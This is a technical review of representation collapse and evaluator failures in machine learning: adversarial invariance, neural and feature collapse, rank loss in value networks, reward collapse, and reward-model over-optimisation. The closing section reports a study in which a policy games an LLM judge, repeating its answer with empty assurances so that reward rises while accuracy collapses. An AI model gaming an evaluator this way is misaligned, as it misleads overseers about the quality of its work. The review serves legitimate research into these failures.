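| 1 | 0 to 2 | The true boundary is allowed, but a cut-off of 1.5 labels water at 1 °C as ice |
| 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Every permitted cut-off labels water at 0.4 °C as ice |
| 2 | 1 | All water between 0 and 1 °C is labelled ice |

With ε at 0.5, the verdict can change even though the ice has not melted, which is excessive sensitivity. With ε at 1.5, the verdict has to stay the same even if the ice warms from −1 to 0.4 °C and melts. No single ε suits both examples, because the ice melts after warming by one degree, while the water can cool by almost three degrees without freezing. Test accuracy is 100% in every row, so it does not reveal these problems.

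The size of a change to an image is a poor guide to whether its class has changed. Changing a few pixels can turn a 3 into a 5, while a much larger change in brightness leaves it a 3. A better distance measure would put every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because a classifier could use it to find the nearest known example and copy its label.

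They also explain how a classifier can be too stable and still do well on test data. In their model task, the true class is the sign of a feature that equals ±0.5, so a change of just over 0.5 can reverse it. Another feature equals ±1 and has little to do with the class in general, but matches it closely in a tidied dataset. A classifier that uses only this second feature is accurate on that dataset and stable under changes of up to 0.99, well past the point where the class changes. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is one such feature. It predicts fairly well whether a digit in the dataset is an 8, but is a poor predictor in general.

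### Tests of newer and larger networks

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that classifiers still keep their labels when images change drastically. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset by at least a set distance, choosing changes that preserved the network's original label. A ResNet-18 network kept its label every time, with almost complete confidence. When the set distance was largest, people recognised 8% of the altered images (one correct answer in twelve, from a pilot with five participants), compared with 85% of the originals. An adversarially trained network kept its labels just as reliably as the ResNet-18.

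Most of these images had become coloured noise instead of another class, so they do not meet Tramèr and colleagues' definition, which requires a person to see a different class. The images show that a network can classify a meaningless image with very high confidence, but they are weaker evidence that it would still label an image "dog" after a cat had replaced the dog.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how varied the images are that a network confidently assigns to one class. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network gave the class a probability above 90%. From many such images they computed the participation ratio,

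d = (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

where each λⱼ is the variance along one independent direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and equals the number of dimensions if it is spread evenly.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, whereas real photographs of a single class had a d of about 10. The pattern held at higher resolution for an ImageNet network and for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP's d was above 135,000 out of 150,528, whether the caption described a bedroom or was a string of random letters. Each search began with noise and stopped as soon as it succeeded, so these figures partly reflect the variety of the noise. They are still good evidence that almost any starting point lies close to an image the network confidently misreads.

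Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those that better resisted small changes had a lower d, down to about 250. Adversarial training therefore seems to help here, though it made the problem worse in Tramèr and colleagues' tests. The two results are compatible because Salvatore and colleagues searched the whole space of possible images, most of which look like noise, while Tramèr and colleagues tested recognisable digits close to real ones. The CIFAR-10 networks were also trained to resist changes of up to about 0.03 per pixel, a tenth of the distance used for MNIST, so fewer real changes of class fall within that range. Part of the reduction in d may come from the 90% cut-off, since robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident even on real images they classify correctly.

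*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) gives further evidence that robust training has mixed effects. The researchers searched for images that changed a network's internal representation as much as possible while keeping a later unit's response the same. When they altered the representation in deep layers of adversarially trained networks, the resulting images were much harder for people and other networks to classify. Standard networks showed the opposite trend. None of this shows how the large multimodal models of 2026 behave, because the only multimodal model Salvatore and colleagues tested was CLIP, from 2021.

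### Neural collapse

A classifier can also lose distinctions within a class. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven image datasets and continued long after the networks had learned to label nearly all the training images correctly. The embeddings of each class gradually converged on their average, the class mean. The researchers called this neural collapse and measured it by comparing the variation within classes, Σ_W, with the variation between them, Σ_B:

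NC1 = tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / C.

Here C is the number of classes, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal and ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse. NC1 falls towards zero as the classes collapse.

The class means also spread out as evenly as possible around their common centre. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means approaches −1/(C − 1), so the angle is about 96° for ten classes. The weights of the final layer line up with these means, so the network ends up assigning each input to the class whose mean is nearest.

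For the classes in the training data, this is mostly harmless and often useful. Test accuracy rose during the extra training in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, and the median change over all 21 was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. It also took larger changes to an image to alter its label. But on ImageNet, the hardest dataset, accuracy fell for two of the three networks, in one case from 65.0% to 62.4%.

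Collapse becomes a problem when someone needs a distinction that the training labels did not include, such as a dog's breed when every dog has the same embedding. When each of ten classes has collapsed to a single embedding, the embeddings vary in at most nine dimensions. A low effective rank is therefore normal in a classifier, though it is a warning sign in value networks.

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared two layers of a VGG17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, one more collapsed than the other. They trained a small classifier on each layer's embeddings to recognise new classes from eight other datasets. They also measured how many images from those datasets the network accepted as familiar when the cut-off was set to accept 95% of familiar images.

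| Layer | NC1 | Error on new classes | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less collapsed | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| More collapsed | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |

Collapse made new classes harder to learn but unfamiliar images easier to detect, perhaps because tight clusters have more empty space around them. The layers compared also differ in depth, so collapse may not explain the whole difference.

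The network in the table was designed to have both kinds of layer. A term in the loss pushes each embedding in the earlier layer away from its nearest neighbour, while later layers with fixed weights encourage collapse. The network's error on new classes was 41.9%, compared with 49.5% for an ordinary VGG17, and it accepted 65.1% of unfamiliar images, compared with 94.9%. Its error on the trained classes was slightly higher, at 12.6% compared with 12.2%. The improvement on new classes depended on replacing batch normalisation, a standard way of rescaling activations. With batch normalisation, the redesigned network's error on new classes was 52.0%. The redesign hardly affected a small vision transformer's error on new classes.

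### When unfamiliar images look familiar to the network

In feature collapse, a network places unfamiliar images among the embeddings of familiar ones. This differs from neural collapse, which brings together the embeddings of images of the same class. A network trained on animals might give a photograph of a house number nearly the same embedding as a cat, and any later check on that embedding would treat the house number as familiar. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) notes that networks with feature collapse can have the same test accuracy as networks without it.

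van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, studied networks whose final layer is a Gaussian process, a model that becomes less certain as an embedding gets further from the training examples. Its loss includes the term log|K + σ²I|, where K contains the similarities between training embeddings, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. For two examples with similarity k and no noise, the determinant is 1 − k², which falls from 0.75 to 0.19 as k rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Training therefore rewards the network for squeezing embeddings together, and unfamiliar images can be squeezed in with them.

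The proposed remedy is to make the network roughly preserve distances. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, write the constraint as

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂),

where f(x) is the embedding of x, d is distance, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower bound stops different images from sharing an embedding. The upper bound stops small changes to an image from moving its embedding too far.

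Developers can encourage this in three ways. A gradient penalty penalises embeddings that change too quickly or too slowly as the input changes, but it can make training unstable. A reversible network can guarantee limits on both but needs much more memory. The most common method combines spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, with residual blocks, which add a layer's output to its input. If a block computes x + g(x), and g multiplies distances by at most c, where c is below 1, then the outputs for two inputs are at least 1 − c times as far apart as the inputs.

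Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested this last method by training networks on CIFAR-10 and measuring how well they identified photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar. For one type of Gaussian process, AUROC was 0.959 with the constraint and 0.498 without it, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was similar, at 95.7% with the constraint and 93.6% without it. For another type of Gaussian process, AUROC was 0.958 with the constraint and 0.876 without it. However, the constrained and unconstrained networks had different architectures, so the constraint may not account for the whole difference.

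Mukhoti and colleagues found that a Gaussian process was unnecessary. They trained an ordinary classifier with spectral normalisation, fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the embeddings of each class, and treated images whose embeddings fell in sparse regions as unfamiliar. The AUROC for detecting images of house numbers was 0.979, compared with 0.944 for a standard network judged by the uncertainty of its class probabilities. For CIFAR-100 images, which look more like the CIFAR-10 training images, it was 0.913 compared with 0.894.

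It is less clear why the method works. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) points out that the guarantee does not hold for the networks developers use, partly because developers get better results when c is above 1. The paper proves a weaker result, that under certain conditions residual blocks preserve distances between blurred versions of their inputs.

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) also presents the lower bound as protection against excessive invariance, but the bound can protect only the embedding. Jacobsen and colleagues' network preserved every detail of the image and still missed changes of class, because its decision used only part of what it had preserved. Pixel distance is also a poor guide to meaning, so an image of a different class may have an embedding only slightly different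 from the original's. Even when an image's embedding is close to those of training images, the predicted label may be wrong. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) cites experiments in which the density of nearby training embeddings was not enough to show whether a prediction was correct.

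## Value networks and reward models whose embeddings collapse

A value network predicts how much reward will follow from a state, and it can give two states different values only if their embeddings differ. During training, the embeddings sometimes collapse into a few dimensions, so states that lead to very different rewards become hard to tell apart. This happens mainly to value networks that learn partly from their own predictions. Reward models learn from people's comparisons of answers instead, but their training can also distort or weaken the distinctions between answers.

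### Counting the dimensions in use

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this shrinkage with the effective rank. They put the embeddings of many states into a matrix, one per row, and computed its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d. Each singular value measures how much of the matrix lies along one of d perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the smallest k for which

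(σ₁ + … + σ_k) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 1 − δ.

With their choice of δ = 0.01, it is the number of directions needed to reach 99% of the total.

Suppose a network gives four states the following embeddings early and late in training.

| State | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 2, 1) | (10, 0.05, 0.03) |
| B | (5, 2, −1) | (10, 0.05, −0.03) |
| C | (5, −2, 1) | (10, −0.05, 0.03) |
| D | (5, −2, −1) | (10, −0.05, −0.03) |
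| Singular values | 10, 4, 2 | 20, 0.1, 0.06 |
| Effective rank | 3 | 1 |

Early in training, the two largest singular values make up only 87.5% of the total, so the effective rank is 3. Late in training, the largest alone makes up 99.2%. This singular value comes from the first number in each embedding, which is the same for every state and so doesn't help tell them apart.

No two states have the same embedding, even late in training, so a final layer could still separate them in principle. To make the values of A and B differ by one point, it needs a weight of 0.5 on the third number early in training and 16.7 late in training. Gradient descent would take a long time to reach such a large weight, and the weight would also magnify any noise. A low effective rank therefore means some distinctions have become hard to use, although they may not have vanished.

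### How a network loses rank by learning from itself

Q-learning trains a value network Q(s, a) to predict the total future reward from taking action a in state s. A developer could wait until the end of each game and train the network on the rewards that actually followed, which researchers call Monte Carlo returns. Q-learning instead takes one actual reward R and estimates the rest with an earlier copy of the network:

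y = R(s, a) + γ max_{a′} Q_old(s′, a′).

Here s′ is the next state, and the discount γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The network learns to match the target y, then replaces the old copy, and the process repeats. Using predictions as targets is called bootstrapping.

Kumar and colleagues explain the loss of rank in two steps. In the first, gradient descent strengthens directions that are already strong within a single round of fitting. In a simplified network with N layers and no nonlinear functions, they found that each singular value σ of the embeddings changes at a rate proportional to σ^(2 − 2/(N−1)) times the loss gradient in that direction. With three layers, a singular value ten times as large grows ten times as fast under the same gradient, so a few directions come to dominate.

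Second, bootstrapping compounds the effect. If the targets are fixed, a network that drops a real distinction makes errors, and training pushes it to restore the distinction. With bootstrapping, the network that has already weakened the distinction also produces the next targets, so the training loss doesn't include part of the error.

A calculation based on another model in the paper, a form of regularised regression, shows how much this matters. Suppose every state leads back to itself, γ is 0.99, and the reward contains one unit of each of two patterns that distinguish states. The correct value then contains 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 units of each. Suppose each fit recovers 90% of the first pattern in its targets but 50% of the second. If a is the fraction of a pattern recovered, repeated bootstrapping settles at q units of that pattern, where q = a(1 + γq), so q = a/(1 − γa).

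| Training targets | First pattern | Second pattern | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| After one fit to the correct values | 90 | 50 | 56% |
| After many fits to the network's own predictions | 8.3 | 1.0 | 12% |

Bootstrapping leaves both patterns far too weak, but it weakens the second much more. Kumar and colleagues prove that in this model the rank tends to fall over successive rounds, although it can rise in some. The proof relies on a technical assumption about transitions between states.

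New rewards can counteract the loss by adding information to the targets. For the simplified network, the researchers derive the bound

rank_k ≤ rank₀ + Σ c_j − Σ ‖Q_j − y_j‖ / λ_j,

where the sums run over rounds 1 to k. The term c_j is the most that rewards and transitions between states can add to the rank in round j, ‖Q_j − y_j‖ is the remaining fitting error, and λ_j is the strength of gradient descent's preference for low rank. When the predictions are nearly correct, the new targets hardly differ from the old predictions and c_j falls to zero. The network can therefore lose rank just as it approaches the right answer. This derivation treats the preference for low rank as an explicit penalty, which is only an approximation of how gradient descent behaves.

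### Evidence from Atari games

Kumar and colleagues trained DQN, a standard Q-learning network for Atari video games, on recordings of past play. The effective rank of its embeddings fell after an initial learning period, often to between 20 and 100 out of 512 dimensions. Game scores generally fell with it. A dataset four times as large did not prevent the decline.

Rank also fell with CQL, a method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the fall, that the network had learned to favour actions missing from the recordings, where there was no data to check its value estimates.

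Other experiments suggested that bootstrapping was the cause. The rank collapsed when the researchers trained the network on bootstrapped targets, even with a fixed policy, but not when they trained it on Monte Carlo returns. In a gridworld, a simple environment in which a program can compute the correct values, the rank collapsed even when every round of fitting began with a randomly initialised network.

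In the gridworld, the researchers could also check whether the embeddings lacked the distinctions or the final layer just didn't use them. They measured how well the best possible linear layer could predict the correct values from the embeddings. The error rose as the rank fell, and by the end of training no linear layer could predict the values, so retraining the final layer would not have repaired the network.

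Rank also fell when the agent kept playing and collecting new data. DQN normally makes one update for every four steps of play. Making more updates per step, which is intended to extract more from the same experience, caused rank to fall earlier and lowered scores.

To counteract the collapse, Kumar and colleagues added a penalty to the loss,

σ_max² − σ_min²,

multiplied by 0.001. It encourages the largest and smallest singular values to move closer together. In the example with four states, it is 96 early in training and about 400 late in training.

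| Method | Data | Median change in score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5% of the recordings | +74.5% |
| CQL | 5% of the recordings | +14.1% |
| Rainbow, an improved DQN | New play | +20.6% |
| DQN | New play | −11.5% |

On recorded data, the penalty improved DQN in all 16 games and CQL in 11 of them. Higher rank may not be the reason, because the penalty also stops the embeddings from growing very large, which may itself help training. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the penalty treats a symptom.

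### Is low rank a cause or a symptom?

In their survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) treat rank collapse as one sign of plasticity loss, in which a network that has trained on changing data becomes worse at learning new targets than a freshly initialised network would be. They describe a later study of training on recorded data, in which the link between rank and performance depended on the learning rate and the activation function. Only a collapse to a very small rank reliably identified networks that had failed to fit their targets, so a fall from, for example, 400 dimensions to 200 is weak evidence of a problem.

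Dead units, which output zero for every state, may also cause low rank. If 400 of an embedding's 512 units are dead, its rank cannot exceed 112. But rank can be low even when every unit is active, for example if they all carry the same signal. Klein and colleagues report that dead units correlate strongly with low rank and that resetting inactive units raised the rank in an experiment. They consider the causal relationship unresolved.

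Large targets may also cause the collapse. As an agent improves, its expected reward rises, and so does the average target. A network can store this average in its weights instead of in the constant term of its final layer, which makes one direction of the embedding much larger than the others. The first number in the four-state example behaves like this, doubling from 5 to 10 without distinguishing any states. If low rank is a by-product of large targets, a penalty on singular values would not remove the cause.

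The remedies Klein and colleagues review are consistent with a broader cause. General regularisation methods often worked better than methods designed specifically to preserve plasticity. Predicting the range a value falls into, instead of the value itself, also let the embeddings represent more. Periodically resetting part or all of a network helps in many environments, but restarting the network did not prevent rank collapse in Kumar and colleagues' gridworld, so resets may help for reasons other than rank.

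The evidence that bootstrapping triggers rank loss is thus fairly strong, but it is less clear how much of the poor performance comes from the rank loss itself. A moderate collapse may do no direct harm, but an extreme one does, because the network can no longer compute the correct values from its embeddings.

Kumar and colleagues experimented with gridworlds, Atari games and simulated robots, so their results do not show that value networks lose rank in language model training. There are reasons to expect a smaller effect there. Klein and colleagues note that methods like DQN, which reuse old data, are usually more sensitive to changes in the environment than methods like PPO, which learn from the current policy's actions. PPO is also the usual choice when language model training includes a value network. If the value network's targets come mostly from the rewards of finished answers, the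 Monte Carlo experiment suggests little compounding. However, Klein and colleagues' survey also describes PPO agents that lost plasticity as their data changed, so using PPO does not rule out the problem. GRPO avoids this risk because it has no value network.

### Reward models that learn the same pattern for every prompt

Reward models do not normally bootstrap, because they train on fixed human comparisons. They can still lose useful distinctions if training continues until they fit almost every comparison, the stage at which classifiers undergo neural collapse. In 2023, researchers described one such failure and called it reward collapse. The reward model still ranks the training responses correctly, but the set of scores it gives them is the same for every prompt.

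Suppose people rank n responses to each prompt from best to worst. The reward model gives them scores r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ … ≥ r_n between 0 and 1, and training maximises

Σ_{i<j} U(rᵢ − rⱼ),

where U is a function that rises with the gap between two scores. The Bradley–Terry loss corresponds to U(d) = log σ(d). If the network is flexible enough to give each training response any score, it can maximise this sum for each prompt separately. The sum depends only on the order of the responses. It contains nothing about the prompt or about how much better one response is than the next, so the best set of scores is the same for every prompt.

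With four responses, the best scores have the form 1, 1 − a, a and 0. The sum becomes

2U(a) + 2U(1 − a) + U(1 − 2a) + U(1).

If the maximum lies between the end points, it satisfies U′(a) = U′(1 − a) + U′(1 − 2a). For U(d) = log d, this gives 5a² − 5a + 1 = 0, so a is about 0.28.

| Function U(d) | Range of scores | Best scores for four ranked responses |
|---|---|---|
| d | 0 to 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
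| log d | 0 to 1 | 1, 0.72, 0.28, 0 |
| −1/d | 0 to 1 | 1, 0.68, 0.32, 0 |
| log σ(d) | 0 to 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| log σ(d) | 0 to 5 | 5, 3.4, 1.6, 0 |

Neither pattern suits every prompt. If two answers to a factual question are right and two are wrong, they should score 1, 1, 0 and 0. Four poems of gradually declining quality should get more spread-out scores. A reward model trained with log d would use the spread-out pattern for both prompts. GRPO would then give the two correct factual answers advantages of 1.29 and 0.58, although both should get the same advantage.

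Accuracy on ranked pairs does not reveal this failure, because the order is still correct. A developer can detect it by comparing the distributions of scores for factual questions and for open-ended requests, and in the extreme case the two distributions are identical.

The proposed remedy is to choose U according to the prompt. A linear function suits questions with right and wrong answers because it pushes scores to the two ends of the range. For open-ended requests, log d or −1/d keeps intermediate scores. Choosing U this way significantly reduced reward collapse in the 2023 experiments. Someone still has to decide which prompts are open-ended, and choosing one function per prompt does not specify which responses to that prompt are equally good.

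Reward collapse can happen even when the embeddings stay distinct. Its derivation assumes that the network can separate all the training responses and give each one any score, and that training reaches the best possible fit. A developer who stops training earlier may therefore see only a mild version. The result applies to the training responses and does not determine how the model will score new ones.

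### Why similar responses receive weak updates

In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) found a different weakness in the Bradley–Terry loss. A reward model trained with this loss learns less from a pair of responses when their embeddings are close together, even if it has ranked them wrongly. This matters for mathematics and programming, where a correct answer and a useless one can differ by a single error.

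Let h⁺ and h⁻ be the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, and let d = r⁺ − r⁻ be the chosen response's lead. If the final layer computes r = ⟨u, h⟩, the size of the gradient for its weights is

‖∇_u L‖ = (1 − σ(d)) · ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖.

The first factor is the prediction error, which is near 1 when the model scores the wrong response much higher and near 0 when it scores the right response much higher. The second factor is the distance between the embeddings, which can outweigh the first.

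For the rest of the network, the distance gives only an upper limit on the gradient. That limit assumes that when two embeddings are close, small changes to the network's weights affect them in nearly the same way. Different responses could violate this assumption, and the network could then still learn to separate them. Xie and colleagues therefore measured the gradients directly on RewardBench. Reasoning pairs had the smallest average distance and the smallest gradients. Among pairs with similar score differences, the gradients grew with distance.

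Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

w = μ / (‖h⁺ − h⁻‖ + ε),

where μ is a running average of the distance and ε is a tiny constant. After each batch, μ keeps 90% of its old value and takes 10% from the batch's average. Training treats w as a constant, so the model cannot reduce its loss simply by moving embeddings apart to shrink the weight.

The next table applies the formula to two invented pairs, with an average distance of 5.

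| Pair | Lead of chosen response | Distance | Usual gradient | Gradient with NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal and a harmful answer, ranked correctly | 2 | 10 | 1.19 | 0.60 |
| Correct code and code with one error, ranked wrongly | −2 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 4.40 |

With the usual loss, the correctly ordered pair changes the final layer almost three times as much as the wrongly ordered pair, whereas with NormBT the wrongly ordered pair changes it more.

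NormBT does not completely remove the effect of distance. A gradient step on the final layer changes a pair's lead in proportion to the size of the gradient times the distance. The change is therefore proportional to the distance squared with the usual loss and to the distance itself with NormBT. In the example, the distant pair's lead would still grow by 5.96 units, compared with 2.20 for the close pair.

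Xie and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on 80,000 pairs from each of two datasets. The table shows the percentage of RewardBench pairs that each reward model ranked correctly.

| Starting model | Training data | All categories, usual loss | All categories, NormBT | Reasoning, usual loss | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Unified-Feedback | 72.3 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 80.7 |
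| Llama 3B | Unified-Feedback | 75.2 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 2B | Skywork | 78.6 | 80.1 | 77.5 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3B | Skywork | 80.3 | 81.5 | 67.1 | 74.6 |

Most of the gain came from reasoning, as the explanation predicts. Where the Gemma models trained with the two losses disagreed, NormBT's additional correct answers were concentrated among pairs with close embeddings. But NormBT did not help in the hard chat category, where one of the two models trained on Unified-Feedback ranked only about 40% of pairs correctly and the other about 50%, with either loss.

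Part of NormBT's improvement may come from limiting very large updates. Capping the total gradient raised Gemma's reasoning accuracy from 75.4% with the usual loss to 78.0%, about half of NormBT's gain. NormBT also needed its running average, without which reasoning accuracy fell to 65.0%. Giving more weight to distant pairs lowered accuracy to 72.9%.

The researchers also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 402 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. A larger reward model gave higher scores to the responses chosen with NormBT. The larger model was also trained on Unified-Feedback, so it may share some of the smaller models' weaknesses.

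By giving close pairs more weight, NormBT also risks amplifying label noise. Some responses have similar embeddings because they are equally good, and the label for such a pair is close to arbitrary. These experiments do not isolate this risk.

### Separating lost information from disagreement

A reward model may give several responses nearly the same score because its embeddings have lost the differences between them, or because the people who compared the responses had preferences that no single score can express. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide a reward model's excess loss between these two causes.

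Let p(y, y′) be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers response y to response y′. Some pairs may look identical to the final layer because their embeddings are the same. Let q(y, y′) be the average of p over all such pairs. The excess loss is the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the lowest loss possible for someone who knew every p. It splits exactly into

E[KL(p ‖ q)] + E[KL(q ‖ σ(r(y) − r(y′)))],

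where KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how poorly q predicts a preference with probability p. Dong and colleagues call the first term the embedding loss, because it measures the information lost when responses share an embedding. The second, the agreement cost, measures how far the remaining preferences are from fitting a single score.

Dong and colleagues' main example has three responses. Two-thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This can happen even if every annotator is consistent, as in Condorcet's voting paradox. A single score cannot reproduce these preferences, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. The three score differences must add up to zero, but the preferences require them to add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the agreement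 cost that grows with the square of the sum the preferences require.

The table compares the cycle with a simpler case in which 90% of annotators prefer A to B. It gives the loss per comparison of two different responses, using the best available scores.

| Preferences | Embeddings | Embedding loss | Agreement cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% prefer A to B | Identical | 0.37 | 0 |
| 90% prefer A to B | Different | 0 | 0 |
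| Cycle of three | Identical | 0.057 | 0 |
| Cycle of three | Different | 0 | 0.057 |

Better embeddings remove the loss in the simpler case, but in the cycle they only move it from one term to the other. The best score in the cycle is the same for all three responses, so equal scores are a reasonable summary of the preferences, and retraining the embeddings would not improve the scores.

Dong and colleagues tested the split on synthetic preferences and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As they added dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, so they conclude that the richest embedding may not be the best.

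That conclusion needs a qualification. Their theorem about adding dimensions assumes that a richer embedding keeps every distinction in the simpler one. A reward model with the richer embedding could therefore reproduce the old scores exactly, so the lowest achievable total on the same data cannot rise. If the measured total does rise, something else must be the cause, such as incomplete fitting. The experiments with direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, used policies fixed in advance. The researchers averaged the policies' implied scores within groups of responses with the same embedding, so these scores were not the best possible ones for each embedding.

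### Does joint training lead to a constant reward?

Developers usually train the embeddings and the final layer together. Dong and colleagues argue that joint training may not find a good balance between embedding loss and agreement cost, and that it can settle only where the reward is constant on the data. Taken literally, the second claim would mean that every reward model either keeps changing or stops ranking responses.

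The result depends on a specific assumption about the data. After each round of training, the share of each response changes according to

new share ∝ old share × e^(β r),

where β is a positive constant. If the shares stop changing, every remaining response to a prompt must have the same reward, because otherwise the higher-scoring ones would still be gaining. This follows from the reweighting alone, whatever the embeddings are. The reward can still differ between prompts.

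Suppose 90% of annotators prefer A to B, and the data start with equal shares of both. The best-fitting reward is higher for A than for B by log 9, or about 2.2. With β = 1, the ratio of A to B becomes 9 to 1 after one round, 81 to 1 after two and 729 to 1 after three. B eventually disappears, and the reward is constant on the data only because a single response is left. The result does not determine how the reward model would then score B.

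Ordinary reward-model training uses a fixed set of comparisons, so this reweighting does not happen. In the same example, training stops changing the scores once A leads by 2.2, and the reward model still distinguishes the two responses.

The result also does not cover policy training with a KL penalty that ties the policy to its starting point. The best policy then has the form

new share ∝ starting share × e^(β r).

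If A and B start with equal shares, the ratio becomes 9 to 1 and stays there, because each round starts again from the original shares. A reward model retrained on these responses would again give A a lead of 2.2, so the process has settled even though A and B still receive different rewards.

The process that Dong and colleagues describe is not guaranteed to produce an improvement from one round to the next. Reweighting favours responses with high rewards, and the embedding may be worst at representing the differences among them. In a ten-round simulation that began with a constant embedding, the embedding loss and the total excess loss both increased, while the agreement cost rose or fell depending on the number of dimensions.

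## Judges that accept wrong answers after long training against them

Over-optimisation is training a policy against an evaluator past the point where higher scores mean better outputs. The scores keep rising because the policy produces more of whatever the evaluator overrates. Over-optimisation affects reward models, rubrics, LLM judges and translation metrics.

### Measuring over-optimisation with a stand-in for people

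Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

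They optimised by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In both cases, they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's answers y. Here π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and original policies give an answer. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score followed

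R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α describes the early benefit of optimisation, and β describes how quickly it wears off. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at d = 2, or about 147 answers to choose from, and returns to its starting value at d = 4. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

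Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

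These formulas describe average scores, so they don't show which distinction the proxy fails to make. Two proxies could have the same β even if one overrates long answers and the other overlooks factual errors. Gao and colleagues suggest that random errors in the proxy reduce α, while β mostly reflects answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were better might keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The experiments did not test this explanation or measure whether a proxy could still correctly rank two answers from the same policy late in training, which algorithms like GRPO depend on.

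### A judge's "yes" as the reward

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a policy against an LLM judge on the GSM8K mathematics problems. The judge received the problem, the policy's full solution and its final answer, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to "yes". With several judges or questions, it becomes a weighted sum,

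r = Σⱼ vⱼ Σₖ wₖ log pⱼₖ,

where pⱼₖ is the probability that judge j gives the desired answer to question k, and vⱼ and wₖ are weights that the developer chooses. The policy wrote six solutions to each problem, and a variant of GRPO compared each solution's reward with the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation.

The policy, Qwen3 4B, served as its own judge. Its accuracy started at about 30% and soon passed 90%, closely matching that of a policy whose answers a program had checked against the correct answers. A frozen copy of the original model worked about as well as a judge that changed with the policy.

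When the researchers continued training far beyond this point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer many times and offering empty assurances that it must be right. Rentschler and Roberts compare the judge's behaviour to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever they are asked. Accuracy also peaked and then declined with two frozen judges, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, so the problem can occur even when the judge does not change during training.

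The researchers noticed the collapse only because GSM8K includes correct answers, and a program checked the policy's answers against them. From the reward alone, they would have thought the policy was steadily improving. They did not report how well the judge ranked solutions during the collapse. The judge may have lost the ability to tell right from wrong in the new solutions, or it may have overrated one kind of wrong solution and still ranked the rest correctly.

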